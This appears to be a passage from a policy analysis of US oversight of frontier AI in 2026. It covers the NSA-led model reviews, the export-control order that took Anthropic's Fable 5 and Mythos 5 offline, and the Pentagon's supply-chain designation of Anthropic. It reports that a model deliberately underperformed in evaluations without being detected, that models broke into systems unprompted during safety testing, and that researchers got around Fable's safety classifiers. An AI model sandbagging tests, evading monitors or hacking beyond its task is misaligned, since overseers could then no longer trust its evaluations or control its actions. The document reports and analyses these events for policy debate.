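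OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's statement mentioned partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Approving each customer is close to licensing, which goes well beyond receiving a list of names as a courtesy.

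Officials gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch around 8 July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction therefore lasted roughly twelve days, a small sacrifice for the country if defenders used the time well, but neither OpenAI nor the government has shown that they did. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), and said it was helping officials build "a repeatable process for future model releases".

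GPT-6 Astra went through review next. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and said that it was voluntary but "we of course did it." OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days. It kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That sequence looks much like the one in the order, with a short partner stage.

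It is harder to tell whether other flagship models have followed the same path, because there is no public list and outsiders learn of a review only when a company chooses to mention it. DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA's deputy director wants access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part. Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

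### The NSA and the civilian testers

Before Trump's order, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was expanding its model testing. On 5 May it announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026), adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. A month later the order gave the final decision on covered models to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body, a choice that *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) singled out as notable. Officials then told the center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

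Supporters of the NSA can point out that NIST still has a say in the design of the benchmark, and that the civilian center still tests models, though it has lost the final decision and its public voice. In June its researchers tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stricter limits, and by Anthropic's account judged them extraordinarily strong.

The loss of the center's public reports seems the more serious of the two, because outside researchers could read them and challenge the center's methods. There are good reasons to let the NSA use its classified expertise to decide how dangerous a hacking tool is, but those reasons don't require the center to withhold findings that it could safely publish.

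### Secret tests and secret rules

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who evaluates the most powerful models, on what terms, and who learns the results. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained of a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs out of faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

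The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If the NSA published them, developers could train for the test and foreign hackers could learn what American agencies know about particular weaknesses. The argument hardly applies to the rules of procedure, such as how long a review lasts, which offices conduct it and how a company can dispute the result. Publishing these rules would help small developers a great deal and attackers little. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that missed the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join.

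Even the classified tests need some outside scrutiny, because a model can mislead its examiners. OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade its monitors, so this does not show that Astra would hide its abilities unprompted. But a benchmark that records only what a model does during the test could still rate a dangerous model as safe. If the NSA has solved this problem, independent scientists with security clearances could confirm it without publishing any test questions.

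### Who checks the examiners

The order does not require officials to report anything to Congress, including how many models they have reviewed, how long each review took or whom they picked as partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a White House that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democrats, or one that favours a company in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that the public could not find out if it did.

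Several senators have already written to the administration about the framework, and congressional committees can still call officials to testify, ask for classified briefings and attach conditions to the agencies' budgets. But committees need a majority that wants to use these powers. A regular classified report would work under any majority, and the government would give up very little secrecy by providing it.

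### Attention to hacking alone

Trump's threshold depends entirely on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if the criteria are too narrow.

One practical argument for starting with hacking is that testers can give a model a piece of software and see whether it breaks in, but they can't safely check whether instructions for a pathogen would work. The evidence of danger from hacking is also unusually strong. The framework doesn't define "national security risks", so the phrase may allow officials to look at other threats, but outsiders can't be sure.

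The break-ins during safety testing reveal another limit. A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, but those incidents were worrying because nobody had asked for the hacking. A review meant to prevent them would have to study how models behave as well as how capable they are.

### How voluntary the scheme is

A company may legally ignore the whole process, but the Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only and sees the export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Memorandum 11 directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models widely, so a developer that refuses a review might also reasonably fear losing government contracts.

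Supporters can answer that every large customer influences its suppliers, and that no company has to take federal work. That is a fair description of ordinary purchasing, but it is less convincing when the customer can also bar foreigners from a product, as the government did to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot know the consequences of refusing until a developer openly does so.

Anthropic had cooperated with the government, so its experience does not quite fit the theory that the government punishes companies that refuse. It had worked with officials for weeks while they developed the approach in the order. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the US government took part in thousands of hours of adversarial testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch. Three days after the launch, the government acted against both models. Cooperation evidently gave Anthropic no assurance, which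 weakens the bargain that a voluntary scheme depends on.

The administration still prefers voluntary arrangements. By mid-October, it and several leading companies had released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes this as a path towards self-regulation. On the day the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic offered staff and compute for official testing and promised to join the clearinghouse. It also asked for firmer rules, "codified in strong regulation and applied equally", with a process open enough for developers and defenders to know what to expect.

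## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model, so when they wanted to stop Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, they used export law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access to its two newest models, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either.

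### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

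Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around some of these safeguards and got Fable to identify software flaws. The government learned of their report. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress, according to S&P Global (2026).

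Accounts conflict about what happened next. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic mentioned no such request in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and called the affair a misunderstanding.

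Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, a little over three days after Fable became public. Its other models stayed online.

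The government first eased the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed under the original order. The government therefore eased restrictions on the model with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it was more worried about who the users were than about what the model would refuse to do. OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 also on 26 June.

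Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. He wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Is-informed letters

Exporters usually check published rules to find out whether they need a licence, but an is-informed letter imposes a new requirement immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China, and Just Security notes that they often precede broader public restrictions. Commerce is using them more, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), and sent some to Nvidia in 2025.

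Commerce can issue the letters quickly because it doesn't have to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to formally approve the letter that creates the licence requirement. At a House hearing in July, Kessler said the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

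Speed is an advantage if a shipment is about to leave for a hostile army, but it is also a reason to keep such letters narrow, since nobody outside Commerce has to check the reasoning first. A letter about chips typically restricts sales to particular buyers or a particular country, whereas Anthropic's covered almost everyone who was not American. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

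### The legal basis

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter confirmed lawyers' guess that Lutnick was relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He cited section 4817(b)(1) of the codified Act and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce issues under the Act.

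Under Section 4817, the president first leads a regular process, involving several departments, to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security" (GovInfo). This process must include a period for public notice and comment. Commerce then sets controls under subsection (b)(1) on the "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (FindLaw). It may use interim controls while it works out permanent rules, and the law gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a licence.

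Congress therefore approved the shortcut that Lutnick took, but on a plain reading only for technology that has been through the first step. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. Kessler's testimony suggests that there was no such process for these two models. The government might answer that an earlier finding about AI in general was enough, but it would then have to produce that finding.

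Under Section 744.22(b), Commerce may tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach, or be used for, a military-intelligence organisation, such as Russia's GRU, in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, along with a group that includes Iran and North Korea. It defines the forbidden use quite narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing listed military items in support of one of these organisations.

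Officials also review applications under this section with a "presumption of denial". Anthropic could have applied for a licence to serve a hospital in Toronto, but the officials' default would have been to refuse it.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing what a foreign intelligence service might do with these models, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country, on that basis. Commerce could reply that a ban limited to the listed countries could be evaded, since a Russian officer can open an account through a front company in Portugal. That would justify some of the order's breadth, but it is a poor reason for locking out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who had presumably passed the company's checks and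 whom Lutnick exempted two weeks later.

The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a visiting colleague from India, the engineer has exported them to India. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the national laboratory SLAC, lists visual inspection, conversation, written exchange and hands-on training as ways a release can happen.

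### Whether using a model is an export

To apply these rules to Anthropic's customers, Commerce had to take two steps it had not taken before.

The order had to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology roughly as the information required to develop, produce or use some other product, such as the blueprint for a missile part. Lutnick did not identify any product that required Fable or Mythos. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped, would have controlled model weights but, as Mayer Brown points out, not models as such. The distinction between weights and models matters because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights.

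Commerce also had to treat the customer's use as an export, which conflicted with its own past advice. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet did not fall under the export rules, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. The bureau added that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. Seventeen years later, Anthropic shut down two products because it could not determine its customers' nationality.

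In a second opinion, in 2011, the bureau decided that cloud companies were not making deemed exports when their foreign technicians could reach customers' controlled data (Nixon Peabody, 2011). The advice covered only the customers' content. A company might still need a licence if a foreign technician got access to other controlled technology, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. That limit weakens Anthropic's position on its own staff, because an engineer who handles the weights sees much more than a customer does.

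The third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), gives the government a possible argument. In it, the bureau considered foreigners who use a program on an American server without downloading it. It found no export of software, but said that "there may be export of technology in this context".

Commerce can base an argument on that sentence. The customers in the 2009 case ran programs on rented machines, and the provider could not see what they were doing. An AI model, however, writes the answer itself, and the answer can contain information the customer never had. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some answers might themselves count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. He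 considers the government's framework "facially plausible", but does not say the same of its earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

But Lutnick's order covered the models themselves, not just dangerous answers, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let Fable help a foreign student in Ohio with an essay. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that most of the answers at issue did not exist yet. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything.

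Commerce might also rely on distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If distillation can extract a model's abilities, access to the model begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The law review draws a parallel with ordinary software that is awkward for this argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

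The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend existing controls to the remote use of American goods, software or technology where that use could seriously endanger national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Supporters say it would close a loophole that lets foreign adversaries rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The bill was still pending in the Senate when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it on 25 June.

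Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks the power it used. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what a 2018 law means, and legislators sometimes remove doubt by spelling out a power an agency already has. The three opinions are stronger evidence against Commerce because Commerce wrote them and still had them on its website when it sent the letter.

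The government had other options. The law review considers the sanctions law, which the Treasury has used to restrict cloud services for Russia, but that law forbids restrictions on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on every model that has them. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models, though the question about remote access would remain unresolved.

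### Was the danger serious enough?

The order could be lawful and still be a mistake, and most of the public argument was about the danger. The government's best defence starts with the fact that Fable is the same model as Mythos with safeguards added. Anthropic itself ranks Mythos above nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so a hole in the safeguards could give anyone those abilities. The warning came from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success, and officials say they asked for voluntary action first. They also had to decide quickly. The government can reverse a mistaken shutdown in a few weeks, but it cannot take back an attack tool once a foreign intelligence service has it.

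Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told the House that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also presented the order as progress towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. Some outsiders were willing to believe the danger was real. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, or may have been a misguided or disproportionate response.

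Anthropic replied that it had run the same tasks on other models and that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. They come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable.

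When a member pressed Kessler during his testimony on who had analysed the risk, he pointed to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But by Anthropic's account, the center's researchers had judged both Fable's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, because strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but the government would have to explain why this gap was serious.

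Anthropic's broadest argument was that recalling a model over one narrow bypass, if officials did the same to every developer, would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This follows if any bypass is enough to justify a recall, since Anthropic says no developer can yet make a model fully resistant. It had warned at Fable's launch that people would probably find ways around the safeguards. But Lutnick never stated a standard. He might have been applying a much narrower one, such as recalling a model only if a bypass unlocks abilities that no public model has. That standard would halt few releases, and Anthropic's results suggest that Fable would not have been recalled under it.

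Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. A scale written by the companies will tend to suit them, but officials could adopt the four criteria and set their own cutoff.

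Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. *The Fable Fiasco*, from R Street, a free-market think tank that generally dislikes such controls, quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the order an "own goal" for national defence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* supports government oversight of AI but objects to the use of export control, which it calls the "least answerable" instrument available. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, stresses that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable before its launch.

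There is a case that the order was too broad, whoever is right about the bypass. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt remedies because it lacks proportionate ones. Lutnick's second letter suggests that a less blunt remedy was available. On 12 June, he could have exempted Anthropic's staff and a list of trusted defenders while keeping Fable from everyone else until the company fixed it. His first letter instead barred access by foreign engineers who might have been repairing the model.

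Rozenshtein also noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, and the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. This doesn't prove anything about Lutnick's motive, but a published standard would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that Anthropic was singled out.

### What the shutdown cost customers

Nobody has published a total for the losses. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people", all of whom lost access without notice on a Friday evening. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so the damage was greatest for businesses that had quickly built Fable into their work.

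The Glasswing partners also lost Mythos, so those who had been using it to find and fix flaws had to stop for two weeks. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The harm to defenders damages the government's case most, because the government was protecting the same systems as the defenders.

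Some of the order's effects outlasted it. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more of Fable users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other companies to consider whether they could sort users by nationality if they received a similar letter. A developer that could do so could keep serving Americans, but it would have to collect identity documents from ordinary chatbot users.

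In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators warned that customers who cannot predict the next restriction may avoid building American models into important work. They asked for the standards behind such orders and for an appeal process with notice, deadlines and a chance to submit technical evidence, none of which Anthropic had on 12 June.

### The terms of the withdrawal

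In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three commitments by Anthropic. According to DW, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

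The most far-reaching part is the reference to "future models", which gives Commerce a say in how Anthropic releases products that do not exist yet. The original order restricted only two products, over a particular weakness. Neither side has published detailed terms for the protocols. They might amount to a point of contact and scheduled meetings, or to something close to preclearance for one company.

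Anthropic's own account is more detailed and includes more commitments. The company promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that government testers could try to break the safeguards before release. It also said it would quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, let officials see its threat reports before publication, and help with a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

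Much of this is sensible, and Anthropic says part of it continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But Anthropic made the promises while the government was keeping its best products off the market, so they are weak evidence of what it would have offered freely. The senators also questioned this pressure, asking what law allows officials to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls and how officials record those demands.

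Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. Legion, an American start-up with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* quotes the company telling the court that each day without the model "sidelines its engineers" and erodes its ability to survive.

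Legion's main argument was that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export law, because using a model over the internet is not a release of technology. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which are protected under the emergency powers law behind American sanctions. The second argument looks weaker, because Lutnick relied on a different statute, which lacks that protection.

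The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. With its model back and no order left to cancel, Legion dropped the case. Its lawyers announced no ruling. One of them, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that until there are clear rules, "every company building on American AI faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

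That ending left Commerce with a practical precedent but no legal one. No judge had the chance to decide whether a model on a company's own servers is "technology", or whether answering a foreigner's question exports it. Also undecided are whether a rule about military spies in a handful of countries can support a ban on nearly all foreigners, and whether Commerce may impose interim controls on a technology that no interagency process has identified. The bureau's published advice favours the companies on whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. A developer that received a similar letter could cite that advice in court, but its product would probably be offline while it waited for a ruling. Most judges would take longer than 18 days to rule, so the power will be hard to test as long as Commerce uses it briefly.

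## The case for military control over AI suppliers

Several judges ruled on an earlier measure against Anthropic, though none ruled on the export order. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California set aside one designation, finding that it punished the company for criticism. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld another, finding that it was a fair response to a security risk.

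### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history, most of it undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding.

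In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and on 26 February Amodei publicly refused.

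### The Pentagon's argument

Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that limit what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that makes missiles does not choose their targets. If every supplier added its own prohibitions, commanders would need legal advice on which equipment they could use for each mission. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

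The Pentagon also worries about how much control a developer keeps over its AI, a concern it has less often with missiles. The developer trains its model to behave in certain ways, nobody can fully inspect the result, and the military depends on that developer for the next version. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines.

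Michael could point to some incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive later questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, he objects to a vendor taking on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses. This is a good objection to a supplier that decides case by case, but it is weaker against a written restriction that both sides agreed in advance, because a government that dislikes the restriction can refuse to sign.

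### Anthropic's argument

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic sells. His argument on autonomous weapons was mostly about engineering. He said Anthropic knew from training and testing Claude that it could not yet do the job reliably. Setting that limit is like an aircraft maker refusing to certify a plane for a certain load, which does not put the maker in command of the air force.

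Amodei wrote that AI makes possible new kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote today's laws. Officials can lawfully gather many small facts about a person, but for most of history they lacked the staff to assemble them for everyone. AI removes that limit without any change in the law, so requiring surveillance to be lawful protects people less than it used to.

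This is harder to defend than the point about weapons, since Anthropic would be enforcing a stricter rule than the one Congress wrote. But the restriction applied only to Anthropic's product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them. As long as several companies sell comparable models, one company's refusal does the government little harm. If a single company were far ahead, its refusal could determine what the government was able to do, and the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives would be much stronger.

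Military opinion was divided. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the Washington case, as did employees of OpenAI and Google.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth did threaten to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the meeting of 24 February, and the government did not dispute her account. She reported Hegseth saying that if Anthropic refused his clause, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

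The Act's main power lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. His power to dictate the terms is much less clear. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would have had an easier case for removing a clause from a contract than for making Anthropic's engineers train a different model. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court considered the question.

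Lin saw the two threats as contradictory, because one treats Anthropic as essential and the other treats it as a danger. Those descriptions could both be true, since an army can badly need a product and distrust the company that makes it, and the need makes the distrust more serious. But they lead to opposite remedies, and an official who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company they suspected to supply more software.

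### Two laws and a social media post

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

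The formal designations followed on 3 March, and Hegseth relied on two laws that are easily confused.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What officials can bar | The supplier's products in national security systems, whether it is a contractor or subcontractor | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
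| Warning to the company | Not required by the statute; the Pentagon must explain itself to Congress | Required in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | Ordinary federal trial court | Only the appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

Congress wrote both laws mainly to counter hidden threats. It passed the older one because it feared global supply chains would let enemies slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law followed alarm about the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. An American company that openly argues over a contract is an odd target for either law, though the words "any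 person" in the 2018 law can include one.

Hegseth's post forbade Pentagon contractors to deal with Anthropic even on unrelated business, which neither law allows. The government later conceded that this part of the post had no statutory basis. It also told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work not done for the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors could not have learned this from the post alone. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

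### The court cases up to November 2026

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In the California case, it challenged the designation under § 3252 and the two posts. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending all three while the case continued. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

In Washington, Anthropic challenged the designation under § 4713 and asked for a similar suspension. Three judges refused on 8 April but sped up the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reconsidered its designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*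 (Foretek, 2026). Anthropic challenged this too, and the court joined the two petitions.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and violated § 3252 and the Pentagon's own rules. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

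The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

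For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its business with defence contractors on work that isn't for the Pentagon.

### Where the judges disagreed

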